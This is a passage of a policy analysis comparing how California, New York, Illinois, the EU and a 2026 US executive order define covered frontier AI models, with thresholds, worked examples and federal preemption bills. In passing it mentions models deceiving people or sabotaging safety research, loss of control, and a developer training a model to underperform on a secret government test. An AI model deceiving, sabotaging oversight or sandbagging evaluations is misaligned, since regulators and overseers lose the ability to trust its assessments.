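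Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026) reports that Newsom asked Congress and President Trump to adopt California's framework or treat it as a floor. If Congress instead adopted a narrower definition, the alignment clause would require CDT to recommend that definition to the Legislature unless it conflicted with the purposes of SB 53.

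## Overlapping definitions in New York, Illinois and the European Union

New York and Illinois have copied the definition of a frontier model in California's SB 53 almost word for word. From 1 January 2027, all three states will use the same compute threshold, counting rule and revenue test. The European Union's AI Act sets its main threshold ten times lower, at 10^25 operations, so a developer that offers a model in all four places has two compute thresholds to check. But each government can revise its definition independently.

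### New York's two definitions

New York's Legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025, three months before Newsom signed SB 53. Its first definition looked more like SB 1047's. Under the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), a frontier model was either:

- a model trained with more than 10^26 operations at a compute cost of more than $100 million; or
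- a model produced by distillation from such a model, at a compute cost of more than $5 million.

The developer would have estimated the cost much as under SB 1047, but only for the final training run. No official could change any of the numbers.

The duties applied only to a "large developer", meaning one that had trained at least one frontier model and had spent more than $100 million in total on compute for frontier models. A developer whose model met the first definition had already spent that much on a single run, so the spending test mattered only for companies that distilled other developers' models. A company that spent $6 million on each distilled model would have had to make about 17 of them to become a large developer. The distillation rule would therefore mostly have covered the smaller models of companies that already had a large one.

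CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of state and international rules from a Washington think tank, suggests that New York added the distillation rule because of concerns about DeepSeek-R1. The rule probably would not have covered that model. DeepSeek would have had to distil it from a model that exceeded both 10^26 operations and $100 million, and also meet the spending test. CSIS objects instead that developers may find ways other than distillation to build small, powerful models.

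Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 and amendments to it in March 2026. The amending bill (New York State Senate, 2026) repealed and replaced the original text. The new version uses SB 53's definitions of a frontier model and a large frontier developer, with the same counting rule and revenue test, and drops the original's cost floors and distillation rule.

MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations* attributes changes in the final version of the RAISE Act to a wish to align with California. According to *New York Amends the RAISE Act*, a comparison by the law firm Morrison Foerster, New York and California now require identical safety frameworks and transparency reports.

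The amendments changed which developers have duties in New York. With H100s at $1 an hour, training a model with 1.2 × 10^26 operations costs about $83 million, so the 2025 text would not have covered the model, but the final law does. Using 10^25 operations to distill a frontier model into a new one costs about $14 million at $2 an hour. The 2025 text covered the new model, but the final law does not. A start-up with little revenue that trains a model with 3 × 10^26 operations has moved from the full set of duties to the lighter set.

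New York kept a few of its own provisions on scope. The act applies only to frontier models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in the state. It exempts academic research at accredited New York colleges and universities, as well as Empire AI, a research computing consortium.

### What New York's new office can change

A new office in New York's Department of Financial Services will administer the law from 1 January 2027. Starting on 1 January 2028, the office must send the governor and legislative leaders a yearly report that includes "recommended updates to this article, if any". The definition would change only if the Legislature then passed a bill.

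The office can also make rules "as needed" to implement the act, and it may consider additional reporting requirements. These provisions do not mention the definitions. A court would be unlikely to let the office replace 10^26 with another number, because that number is in the statute and an implementing rule cannot contradict the statute.

The office might still be able to settle which operations developers count. Like SB 53, the statute leaves some doubt about those used to generate practice answers for reinforcement learning. If New York issued a rule that included them and California left the question open, a model that used 0.8 × 10^26 operations for other training and 0.3 × 10^26 to generate answers would be covered in New York and disputable in California, even though the two statutes would still have the same wording.

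New York's act omits SB 53's alignment clause, so if Congress adopted a different definition, the office could recommend it but would not have to. The act does let the office accept a federal standard in place of its own incident-reporting rules, much as California's does. A developer that uses this option must send New York copies of its federal reports.

### Illinois's version

Illinois's governor signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the law's formal name, has the same threshold, counting rule and $500 million revenue test as the California and New York laws.

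Illinois's drafters seem to have worked from New York's text as well as California's, since the Illinois law appears to copy a drafting error from New York's. Both laws set a penalty of $1,000 a day for operating a "large frontier model" without filing a disclosure statement. They define "frontier model" and "large frontier developer" but not "large frontier model," which presumably means a frontier model belonging to a large frontier developer.

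New York and Illinois define a frontier developer slightly differently. New York covers a person who has trained a frontier model, or started to, and who "has used, or intends to use" enough compute to meet the threshold. Illinois covers a person who trains a frontier model, or starts to, "using computing power that meets the technical specifications". In New York, as in California, a company that adds 5 × 10^25 operations to someone else's frontier model is not a frontier developer. The same is probably true in Illinois, but the wording there is less explicit.

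The Illinois law takes effect on 1 January 2027, but large frontier developers do not have to publish a safety framework until 2028. They must also hire an independent auditor every year from 2028, or from 90 days after they first qualify if that is later. Skadden notes that only Illinois requires an audit.

Illinois gives no agency the power to change the definition. The state's Emergency Management Agency must report to the General Assembly and the governor by 1 January 2029, and every year after, with any updates it recommends. The agency has no instruction to match a federal definition.

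Illinois can accept federal rules in place of its own more broadly than California and New York, where a federal standard can replace only the rules on incident reporting. In Illinois, a developer that meets a designated federal standard counts as complying with the whole act, to the extent that it meets that standard. The Agency must designate any federal law, regulation or guidance that satisfies four conditions, one of which is that it requires independent audits at least roughly as strict as Illinois's.

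Differences between definitions could matter less because a developer can qualify by "meeting the standards stated by" the federal document, which suggests that the document does not have to apply to that developer. If a federal audit rule covered only models above 10^27 operations, the developer of a model trained with 2 × 10^26 could follow it voluntarily and satisfy Illinois law. The developer would still be a frontier developer under that law, but it would have one set of rules to follow.

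### Matching definitions with separate revisers

| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act | Illinois, SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute threshold | More than 10^26 operations | Same | Same |
| Money test for heavier duties | Revenue above $500 million in the previous year | Same | Same |
| Counting rule | Original training plus the developer's later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other material modifications | Same | Same |
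| Who can revise the definition | Legislature, with advice from CDT | Legislature, with advice from an office in the Department of Financial Services | General Assembly, with advice from the Emergency Management Agency |
| First recommendations due | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2028 | 1 January 2029 |
| Duty to align with a federal definition | Yes, for CDT's recommendations, where this fits the act's purposes | None | None |
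| Takes effect | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027, with framework and audit duties from 2028 |

Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), another law firm's summary, treats the three laws as a de facto national standard, which is a fair description of their current definitions. CSIS attributes the similarity partly to state legislators coordinating with each other and hearing from many of the same companies and campaign groups. It also traces the 10^26 figure, which all three states use, to Executive Order 14110. President Trump revoked that order before any of the three enacted its law.

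The similarity may not last, because none of the three laws refers to the others. If California raises its threshold, New York's and Illinois's will stay at 10^26 until their legislatures change them. The National Law Review's *California's SB 53* (2026) advises companies that SB 53's definitions will probably expand over time, but CDT's instructions could just as well support a higher threshold that covers fewer models.

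Suppose California adopts a threshold of 3 × 10^26 operations from January 2028. A large developer with a model at 2 × 10^26 would no longer have duties for it in California. It would still need a framework and a transparency report for New York and Illinois, so it would save little work. For a company that operates in all three states, the threshold that decides whether it has any duties is the lowest one:

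T = min(T_CA, T_NY, T_IL)

where the three terms are the states' thresholds. One state that raises its number gives such a company little relief unless the other two follow, while one state that lowers its number can create new duties immediately. Withdrawing from a state would avoid this, but few companies would give up customers in New York to avoid publishing a document. Crowell's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* points out that the laws also reach developers based elsewhere if people in these states can use their models.

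Other states could add definitions that differ from the start. CSIS reports that a Massachusetts bill, S. 2630, uses the California test, but a Michigan bill, H.B. 4668, defines covered models by cost alone. It would cover models that cost more than $5 million in compute, if the developer's models had cost more than $100 million in total over the previous 12 months. With H100s at $2 an hour, $5 million buys about 3.6 × 10^24 operations. A leading company could then have duties in Michigan for small models that fall far below the threshold in the other states. The Michigan bill was not close to passing when CSIS wrote in mid-2026.

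### The European threshold

The law firm Kilpatrick Townsend (2025) wrote that SB 53's threshold closely tracks emerging federal and international ones, but the threshold is less close to the EU's. The AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has "high impact capabilities", and so presents systemic risk, if its training took more than 10^25 operations in total. Systemic risks are those that are specific to the most advanced models and can significantly affect the EU market.

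Companies whose models present systemic risk must evaluate those models, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against cyberattack. The test for systemic risk does not depend on revenue or cost. A model trained with 5 × 10^25 operations is covered in the European Union but not in California, New York or Illinois.

CSIS reports that, as of May 2026, Epoch AI listed around fifteen models between 10^25 and 10^26 operations and three above 10^26. On those estimates, the European presumption applied to about six times as many models as SB 53. The real ratio may well be lower, since Epoch AI relies on incomplete public information and developers disclose least about their newest and largest models.

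The EU's 10^25 threshold is a rebuttable presumption, unlike the states' 10^26 threshold. A company can argue that its model's specific characteristics keep it from presenting systemic risk. If the European Commission rejects the argument, the heavier duties apply. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as presenting systemic risk, on its own initiative or after a warning from a scientific panel, using criteria in an annex to the Act. It could therefore act on an unusually dangerous model trained with 5 × 10^24 operations, while a US state would need a new statute to do the same.

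Under Article 51, the European Commission can also change the threshold, a power that no official in the three states has. It would do so through a delegated act, a form of regulation that it adopts under authority from the EU's legislature, and it could also add benchmarks and other indicators to the test. SB 1047 would have given GovOps a similar power, but with a yearly deadline that the Commission doesn't have. If the Commission raised the threshold to 10^26, the main European and American thresholds would match for the first time, although the EU could still designate smaller models.

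A second, lower threshold determines whether a model is "general-purpose". The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) set it at 10^23 operations for models that can generate text, speech, images or video. Companies whose models exceed this threshold have lighter duties, such as writing technical documentation and adopting a copyright policy. The threshold is only indicative. In one of the guidelines' examples, a model trained with 10^24 operations falls outside the definition because transcribing speech is the only task it does well.

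The European Commission will base its enforcement on the guidelines, although they do not bind companies and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. The guidelines include an annex on estimating training compute from either the hardware used or the model's architecture. None of the three state laws contains anything comparable, so a developer near California's 10^26 threshold has more freedom to choose a favourable method than one near the EU's 10^25 threshold.

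The duties on general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026. According to EUbusiness, companies have until August 2027 to bring models that were already on the market when the duties began into compliance.

### When a modified model becomes a new one

The European Commission's guidelines treat a company that modifies someone else's model as the provider of a new model if the modification takes more than a third of the original's training compute. WilmerHale's *European Commission Issues Guidelines for Providers of General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) describes this as an indicative test for a significant change in the model's generality, capabilities or risk. Other criteria apply if the company cannot find out how much compute the original took.

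According to Orrick's *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025), anything the original developer does to a model after the large pre-training run is part of the same model's life cycle and never creates a new model. A company that becomes a provider by modifying someone else's model has duties only for its modification.

The state laws use a fixed amount instead of a fraction. If m is the compute that a company adds and C is the compute of the original model, the tests are:

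- European Union: m > C/3
- California and New York, and probably Illinois: m > 10^26

The two tests give the same result when C is 3 × 10^26. The European test is easier to meet when C is below that value. The state test is easier to meet when C is above it, so the states can then cover a company that the EU leaves out. The table applies the rules to four invented cases.

| Case | Three states | European Union |
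|---|---|---|
| A company with $2 billion in revenue trains a model with 5 × 10^25 operations | Not covered | Presumed to present systemic risk |
| A start-up with $50 million in revenue trains a model with 2 × 10^26 | Covered, with lighter duties | Presumed to present systemic risk |
| A company adds 1.5 × 10^25 to an open model trained with 3.8 × 10^25 | Not covered | Provider of a new model |
| A company adds 1.2 × 10^26 to an open model trained with 5 × 10^26 | Frontier developer | Normally not a new provider |

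The last case was rare or non-existent in 2026, because few companies spend over $100 million modifying another company's model. It could become more common as open models grow and post-training takes a larger share of compute.

The rules on developers' updates to their own models also differ. In New York and Illinois, a developer must publish a new transparency report when it releases a "substantially modified" version of a frontier model. A large frontier developer must explain in its framework how it decides when a modification is substantial enough to require a new report, so two companies could make the same update, reach different conclusions, and both comply with the law.

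### One safety framework for several laws

Anthropic's *Sharing our compliance framework for California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act* (2025) announced a single Frontier Compliance Framework for SB 53 "and other regulatory requirements". The framework explains how Anthropic tests its frontier models for risks such as help with weapons and loss of control, and how it protects their weights.

Anthropic also kept its Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary safety policy from 2023. It has two documents to separate what the law requires from what it considers best practice, which may go further, and not because definitions differ. The announcement does not list the other regulatory requirements, but a framework that satisfies California should largely satisfy New York because both states require the same contents.

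In Europe, companies can show that they comply by following the voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice. Anthropic said it intended to sign the code. CSIS cites a 2025 University of Oxford study that compared several companies' published frameworks with the code's safety measures and found much overlap.

OpenAI publishes its commitments in a Preparedness Framework, which was at issue in the first public complaint under SB 53, and Google also publishes a safety framework. There is less evidence on whether they or others, such as Meta and xAI, rely on one document for every jurisdiction. They have little reason under these laws to write several, since a framework can cover more models than any one law requires.

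Most of the duties involve disclosure, so a company can treat a borderline model as covered at fairly low cost. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a comparison of the three state laws from a free-market think tank, calls mandatory transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can. Transparency also suits overlapping definitions, because a company can publish one report for all the states. Illinois's audits will be harder to share this way, and a company may not want to pay for one before it has to.

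Even with a single framework, a developer's duties differ by jurisdiction. After learning of a critical safety incident, a frontier developer will have 72 hours to report it in New York and Illinois, and has 15 days in California. All three states shorten this to 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. The European code sets deadlines of two to 15 days, depending on the harm. New York also requires large frontier developers to file a disclosure statement every two years, and Illinois requires one every year.

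Anthropic still wants a federal law to make the rules consistent across the country. Its proposal would apply only to the largest developers, much as the three states' laws already do.

### Disputes over whether a law covers a model

No one seems to have publicly disputed whether a particular model passed 10^26 operations. The best-known complaint under SB 53 is about what the law required of OpenAI, which both sides treated as covered. Fortune (2026) reported in February that the Midas Project, an AI watchdog group, had accused OpenAI of breaking the law when it released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model.

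OpenAI's framework calls for special safeguards to prevent models with high cybersecurity risk from deceiving people or sabotaging safety research. The Midas Project argued that the model had reached the high-risk level and that OpenAI had released it without those safeguards. OpenAI replied that the group had misread the framework, which required the safeguards only in some high-risk cases, but acknowledged that the wording was ambiguous.

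OpenAI could perhaps have argued that GPT-5.3-Codex was not a frontier model at all, depending on how much later training the company had done. It had used less compute to train GPT-5 than GPT-4.5, and outside estimates put GPT-4.5 fairly close to the threshold. In the dispute that Fortune describes, OpenAI instead argued about the meaning of its own framework. A large developer that has published a framework and promised to follow it may gain little from claiming that the law never applied.

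The lack of disputes over the threshold is weak evidence that it is clear, because outsiders would struggle to raise a dispute. In mid-2025, Epoch AI's estimates put Claude Opus 4 above 10^26 and GPT-4.5 below it. In May 2026, CSIS listed only Grok 3, Grok 4 and GPT-4.5 above the threshold, although the original training of Claude Opus 4 and GPT-4.5 had not changed. A watchdog that relied on either list could have accused the wrong company.

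From 2027, New York and Illinois will each have to publish a list of the large frontier developers that have filed disclosure statements. The lists will show which companies accept that the law covers them, making it easier to dispute whether a missing company is covered. Listed companies also share the cost of running each state's programme, which gives them a small financial reason to point out a missing rival. Illinois's audits will help less, because only companies that already consider themselves large frontier developers will hire an auditor.

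### GovAI's study of delayed releases

If overlapping rules were a serious burden, developers might hold models back from some markets. *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK*, published in June 2026 by GovAI, a research organisation in Britain, examines whether this has happened in Europe. It covers 375 language model releases by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic between June 2018 and May 2026. It compares EU and UK release dates with those in the United States and uses public sources to judge the most likely reason for each delay.

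They found that companies had delayed or withheld 11 percent of the releases in the EU and 7 percent in the UK, for a total of 68 cases. This total apparently counts a model twice if a company delayed or withheld it in both markets. The researchers tentatively attributed 56 cases mainly to regulation and nine to other causes, such as a shortage of computing power or limited language support. Meta had the highest rates, at about 26 percent in the EU and 15 percent in the UK.

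Most of the regulatory cases involved data protection law, especially the rules on training models with personal data. Image, audio and video features ran into more trouble than text features. The researchers found no strong evidence that the AI Act had delayed any release. *GDPR — not AI Act — delayed release of frontier AI in Europe* (Figueiredo, 2026) likewise led with the role of the GDPR, the EU's general data protection law.

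The study's findings bear more on duties than on definitions. Data protection law applies to a company that trains on personal data whether training takes 10^22 operations or 10^27, so moving a compute threshold would not have prevented those delays. The EU and the UK have broadly similar data protection laws, and GovAI attributes the higher EU rate to stricter enforcement and slower guidance on how the law applies to language models.

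GovAI's finding on the AI Act is limited because the Act's rules for general-purpose models applied during only ten months of the period studied, and the Commission could not yet enforce them. No public releases were delayed in the first five months of 2026, which is mildly reassuring, but companies may behave differently now that they can be fined.

A researcher could isolate the effect of the definition by comparing models trained with just over 10^25 operations to models trained with just under that number. If the threshold discouraged releases, models above it should reach Europe later or less often, after controlling for other differences such as image and audio features. Developers might also keep a model slightly below the threshold and release it everywhere on the same day, which a study of delays would not detect.

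GovAI's sample is also limited to four large developers, each with several models. It includes no smaller developer whose only large model is close to a threshold, although differing definitions would affect that kind of company most.

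## Executive Order 14409 and a classified federal test

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026. It created a federal category, the "covered frontier model", for models that do well enough on a classified test of hacking ability. The definition contains no compute threshold or any other number. The name resembles the states' "frontier model", but a model can easily meet one definition and not the other.

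### What the order left to agencies

Section 3 of *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026) gave federal agencies 60 days, until 1 August, to develop a classified process for assessing the "advanced cyber capabilities" of AI models and to set the threshold for a covered frontier model. The Treasury shared the task with the National Security Agency (NSA), which handles electronic intelligence, and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency.

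The director of the NSA makes "such a determination" after consulting other officials. Read literally, the phrase refers to choosing the threshold. Defense One's *NSA wants access to 'all' AI models, top official says* (2026) interprets it as the power to decide which models meet the threshold, and the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) concludes that the director does both.

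Agencies also had to design a voluntary framework under which developers can ask the government whether a model still under development is covered. If it is, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days and help choose "trusted partners", such as operators of critical infrastructure, who get the model early. An earlier draft asked for 90 days, according to Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order*. Under Section 3(c), nothing in the section authorises a mandatory licence or approval for new models.

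### What has become public since August

The White House announced on 3 August that it had finished the framework on time, but did not publish it. An official told Axios, in *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026), that the framework being unclassified did not mean officials would "broadcast" it to everyone. Axios also reported that the threshold is classified. The order's wording is less clear, since it applies the word "classified" to the benchmarking process. Officials could perhaps publish a general description of the threshold and keep the test questions secret.

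The next day, officials went through the framework with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and other companies. Axios' *Scoop* (2026), citing people briefed on the meetings, reports that the framework defines a covered frontier model as one that is closed-source, has state-of-the-art capabilities and poses national security risks. The framework does not clearly define the last two conditions. "National security risks" could also include biological weapons, which would go beyond the cyber capabilities named in the order.

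Companies did not get a copy of the document. Another Axios *Scoop* (2026), from September, reports that officials did not let people at the August meeting scan or photograph it. Sources told Axios that the definition was still unsettled in practice. One described the government as telling companies that they know when they are making a new frontier model, "you know what I mean".

Protect Democracy, a nonprofit group, sued on 1 September for the framework's text, its legal basis and the names of the companies taking part. The administration later declined to produce key documents despite a September agreement with the group, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. In October, *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) reported that the public still did not know which models were covered.

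No official appears to have publicly named a model that the NSA has designated. The government reviewed several models before it finished the framework. *'Baffling': White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) lists Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 and Google's 3.5 Flash Cyber. These are likely candidates for designation, but a review in June or July does not show that a model later met the classified threshold. The NSA's deputy director said in August that the agency wanted access to "all the models", but did not identify any developer that had provided an unreleased one.

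### Capability tests and compute thresholds

Developers cannot measure a model's hacking ability until the model exists, unlike its training compute, and they cannot run the government's test themselves. The order lets them ask about a model during development, but officials at the August meeting encouraged companies to submit models close to release. A company may therefore know for months that California's SB 53 will cover a model but learn its federal status only a few weeks before launch.

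The developer's own cyber tests would give it a rough idea, but the result depends heavily on how testers run them. Suppose a model breaks into a practice system in 5 percent of attempts. If the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is

P = 1 − (1 − 0.05)^k

That gives a 5 percent chance of success with one attempt, 51 percent with 14 and more than 99 percent with 100. If the threshold were a 50 percent chance of success, the same model would fall below it with 13 attempts and exceed it with 14. Better tools or more computing time per attempt could have a similar effect. A developer that doesn't know the NSA's settings could test the same model and get the opposite result.

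Outsiders know even less about the federal test, because they cannot see its threshold, questions or results. With a compute threshold, they can only roughly estimate a model's training compute, but they know the number it has to exceed. The Federation of American Scientists objects that the NSA both sets the standard and applies it, so nobody with the right expertise is in a position to catch mistakes. It proposes that federally funded research centres with secure facilities assess the standards, while government agencies keep the final decision.

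There is a stronger case for hiding the test questions than for hiding the general rule. A developer that knew the questions could train its model to do badly on them, and a foreign government could learn which hacking skills American officials worry about most. Other federal evidence may also be getting scarcer. In June, the *CAISI Letter* (2026) from Senator Budd's office cited reports that officials had told the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a federal testing centre, to stop publishing its findings on frontier models.

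The classified test is much easier to change than a state statute. The order requires agencies to "maintain" the test but sets no schedule and does not require public comment, so they could presumably revise it in weeks. California's compute threshold would normally not change before January 2028. The federal test also needs fewer revisions, because a model that reaches the same hacking skill with a fifth of the compute gets the same score. However, a developer might not learn that the threshold had moved until it asked about its next model.

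The reported "state-of-the-art" condition could reduce this advantage. If it means the best models available at the time, a model covered in August might no longer qualify by the following spring because rivals had overtaken it, even though it was just as capable of breaking into hospital computer systems. An absolute threshold would keep covering such models, and the number of covered models would grow as more companies' models reached it.

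The test described in section 3(a) of the order measures only hacking ability, so a model that could help someone make a nerve agent but was poor at hacking would not meet it. Compute, by contrast, is a proxy for many risks. SB 53, like the revoked 2023 order, also deals with biological weapons and loss of control. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes the new order as part of a shift in federal policy from AI safety towards security.

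### Two models with opposite results

Suppose a company trains a closed model with 3 × 10^25 operations, many of them used to teach it to find and exploit software flaws. The model falls below California's threshold of 10^26, so SB 53 imposes no duties for it. If the model does well enough on the NSA's test, it is a covered frontier model, and the company can offer it to the government before release. If the company declines, it has no duties for the model under either definition.

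Such a model is plausible because better algorithms keep reducing the compute needed for a given ability. Google's 3.5 Flash Cyber may be an example, since Google uses the name "Flash" for its smaller, faster models, but without a figure for its training compute, this is a guess.

Suppose another company trains a general model with 2 × 10^26 operations and removes most material about hacking from its training data. California's law covers the model, and the company has the full set of duties if its revenue is more than $500 million. The NSA's test would probably not cover the model. If the company later added hacking skills with 10^24 operations of fine-tuning, or 0.5 percent of the original compute, that could bring it under the NSA's test without changing its status in California.

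The reported federal framework also excludes open models, including China's Kimi K3 and Qwen, whereas SB 53's definition does not depend on whether a model's weights are public. A lobbyist quoted in Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) said the framework was never the right tool for such models.

| Model | California's SB 53 | Federal test, as reported |
|---|---|---|
| Closed, 3 × 10^25 operations, strong at hacking | Not covered | Probably covered |
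| The same model with open weights | Not covered | Not covered |
| Closed, 2 × 10^26 operations, weak at hacking | Covered | Probably not covered |
| The same model after fine-tuning for hacking | Covered | Possibly covered |

### Whether the order triggers California's alignment clause

SB 53's alignment clause generally requires the California Department of Technology (CDT) to match a definition "adopted in a federal law or regulation", but CDT only has to consider federal guidance. CDT has to decide whether Executive Order 14409 counts as a law or regulation, or as guidance.

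The best argument for treating the order as law is that it binds federal agencies and appears in the Federal Register. California's legislators also knew when they wrote the clause that the 10^26 figure had come from an executive order. It would be odd if they had meant to ignore executive orders, which presidents had used more than any other instrument for AI policy. On this view, the NSA's threshold is the definition the federal government has adopted, and the duty to align with it remains even though its secrecy makes that difficult.

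The same history can support the opposite reading. Legislators had seen a new president revoke his predecessor's definition on his first day in office, and could have listed executive orders if they wanted CDT to follow them. Executive Order 14409 also lacks most features of a law that applies to companies. Just Security points out that it invokes no existing statutory authority, and that a president could not lawfully create a mandatory approval process without such authority or a new law from Congress. Under Section 5(c), the order creates no rights enforceable against the government.

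A more basic problem with treating the order as the source of a definition is that its published text contains a name and a procedure for choosing a threshold, but not the threshold itself. Officials set the threshold and did not issue it as a regulation. Even if CDT accepted that the order is federal law, it could reasonably conclude that the definition was not adopted in that law.

CDT would probably be right to treat the federal test as guidance at most. It could then consider what is publicly known about the test, such as its focus on hacking, without recommending that California copy it. Even if CDT found a duty to align, the exception for the act's purposes would give it a strong reason not to. SB 53 aims to inform the public about several kinds of catastrophic risk, and a secret test for one of those risks would serve that aim poorly. The test also fits poorly with CDT's instructions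 to consider whether developers can know their status early and whether outsiders can check it.

California could get around the secrecy by covering any model the NSA had designated, whatever its compute, because the developer would know the model's status even if the public did not. But asking the NSA for a determination is voluntary, and companies would have a reason not to ask if a designation brought new state duties.

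No federal or California official appears to have said publicly whether the order triggers the clause. The closest thing to an answer comes from the records lawsuit, in which Protect Democracy's *Memorandum of Points and Authorities in Support of Plaintiff's Motion* (2026) argues that a state legislature faced votes on AI standards without having seen the federal framework. Elsewhere, the memorandum names California's legislature. Protect Democracy's *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (2026) lists a supporting declaration from California state senator Josh Becker. The memorandum's argument concerns access to the framework, and CDT will face the same obstacle when it writes its first report.

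A federal regulation that used the NSA's test would be harder for CDT to disregard. The law firm Wilson Sonsini considers a designated model "a strong candidate" for export controls, and expects a replacement for the January 2025 export rule. CDT could still argue that an export control serves a different purpose from SB 53.

### How much a voluntary definition can fragment compliance

The federal definition adds nothing to a developer's legal duties, so a company can ignore it and release its model while complying only with state law. The Congressional Research Service worries that gaps will appear if major developers decline to take part or agencies write narrow criteria.

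In practice, a company may find it hard to refuse. On 12 June, ten days after Trump signed the order, the Bureau of Industry and Security gave Anthropic ninety minutes to comply with an export-control directive. Anthropic suspended Fable 5 and Mythos 5 worldwide, and the Bureau did not fully lift the controls until 30 June. OpenAI, at the government's request, first released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners.

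The progressive Center for American Progress (*The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*) and the right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation (*What Should Be Done*, 2026) both conclude that the voluntary programme is really a licensing system. The events of June are good evidence that the government can delay a release, but weaker evidence that the definition matters, because officials intervened with both companies more than a month before the classified test was due. They did not need a designation to act. Section 3(c) would not have stopped them, since it limits only what section 3 authorises and does not restrict export controls.

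For companies that take part, the main drawback is delay. The 30-day window comes before release to trusted partners, so the public launch could be later still. Early access for those partners might also count as a release under SB 53, in which case the developer would have to publish its California report before the public could use the model. During the federal review, the company's own employees would have limited access to the model. With a federal threshold of 10^26, companies would know earlier whether to expect these delays and restrictions, but the review would not be shorter.

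The companies most likely to go through the review already have duties under state law, and their legal teams can handle one more test. In *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy*, Nolan (2026) reports that some smaller companies working with open weights are unsure whether they can submit their models. Some fear that if the federal definition leaves them out, they could lose customers to closed models that the government has reviewed.

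## Federal bills that would fix or override state definitions

California, New York and Illinois define frontier models in nearly the same words, but federal law doesn't stop them from changing those definitions separately. Congress could prevent this by adopting one definition and preempting state laws that use another. Members have proposed federal definitions since 2024, most thoroughly in the FRONTIER Act, a House bill from July 2026. The bill starts from the same definition as California's SB 53, but it lets a federal official raise the compute threshold and not lower it. Its preemption clause also covers developers that its definition excludes.

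### Proposals before 2026

In December 2024, less than three months after Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047, Senator Mitt Romney and four other senators introduced the Preserving American Dominance in AI Act. It set the compute threshold at 10^26 operations. Every two years, the Commerce Department would have recommended changes, but only Congress could have made them. California adopted a similar arrangement the following year in SB 53, with a state department advising and legislators deciding. The Senate bill lapsed when that Congress ended in early January 2025.

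President Trump then tried to restrict state AI laws without a new statute. His order of 11 December 2025, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence*, told the Attorney General to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court and the Commerce Department to identify the ones it considered onerous. The order does not define a frontier model or set a compute threshold, and as an executive order it cannot displace SB 53 by itself.

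The order could still have led to a federal definition. It directed the Federal Communications Commission to consider a disclosure standard for AI models that would preempt conflicting state laws, and any such standard would have to specify which models it covered. It also directed White House advisers to draft recommendations for Congress, which the White House released in March 2026. According to Biometric Update's *Senate Republicans press national AI framework to preempt states*, the White House asked Congress to preempt state AI laws that impose "undue burdens" and to adopt a minimally burdensome national standard. Preemption would then depend on how much a law burdens developers, so a state law that covered many models but required little of developers might survive, while a narrower law with heavy duties might not.

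### The Great American AI Act draft

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act in early June 2026. It ranged from workforce training to international standards, but Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* calls its frontier model rules the most important part for many companies. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported that the draft would displace state laws for three years.

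Commentators disagreed about which state laws the draft would override. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* reported that it would not override Illinois's SB 315 and similar laws. The law firm DLA Piper's summary, *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026), concluded that the draft could preempt all three state frontier laws. DLA Piper was probably right, because the draft targeted state rules on model development and all three laws regulate model developers.

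The draft would also have required fewer developers to disclose anything. The *Trahan Obernolte AI Framework FAQ* (2026), from the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan, gives the example of California's AB 2013, which requires developers of any size, including start-ups, to publish summaries of their training data. The draft would have preempted that law and required transparency reports only from frontier developers.

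A three-year limit would have given Congress a deadline for reconsidering the federal rules, but it could also have brought back an old definition. If the ban had begun in January 2027 and the state laws had returned unchanged, their 10^26 threshold would have applied again in January 2030, when more than 200 models would exceed it under Epoch AI's central forecast. The states would have had good reason to update their definitions before then, but they might have had to do so without recent experience of enforcing them.

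The Institute for Law & AI recommended in a commentary that Congress not pass the draft as written. It said a similar bill with narrower preemption and somewhat stronger federal powers would be "an excellent first step".

### Who the FRONTIER Act covers

Obernolte, Trahan and four other representatives introduced the frontier rules as a separate bill, H.R. 9925, on 23 July. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) defines a frontier model as a foundation model trained with more than 10^26 operations, counting those used in the developer's later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. This definition is almost the same as SB 53's.

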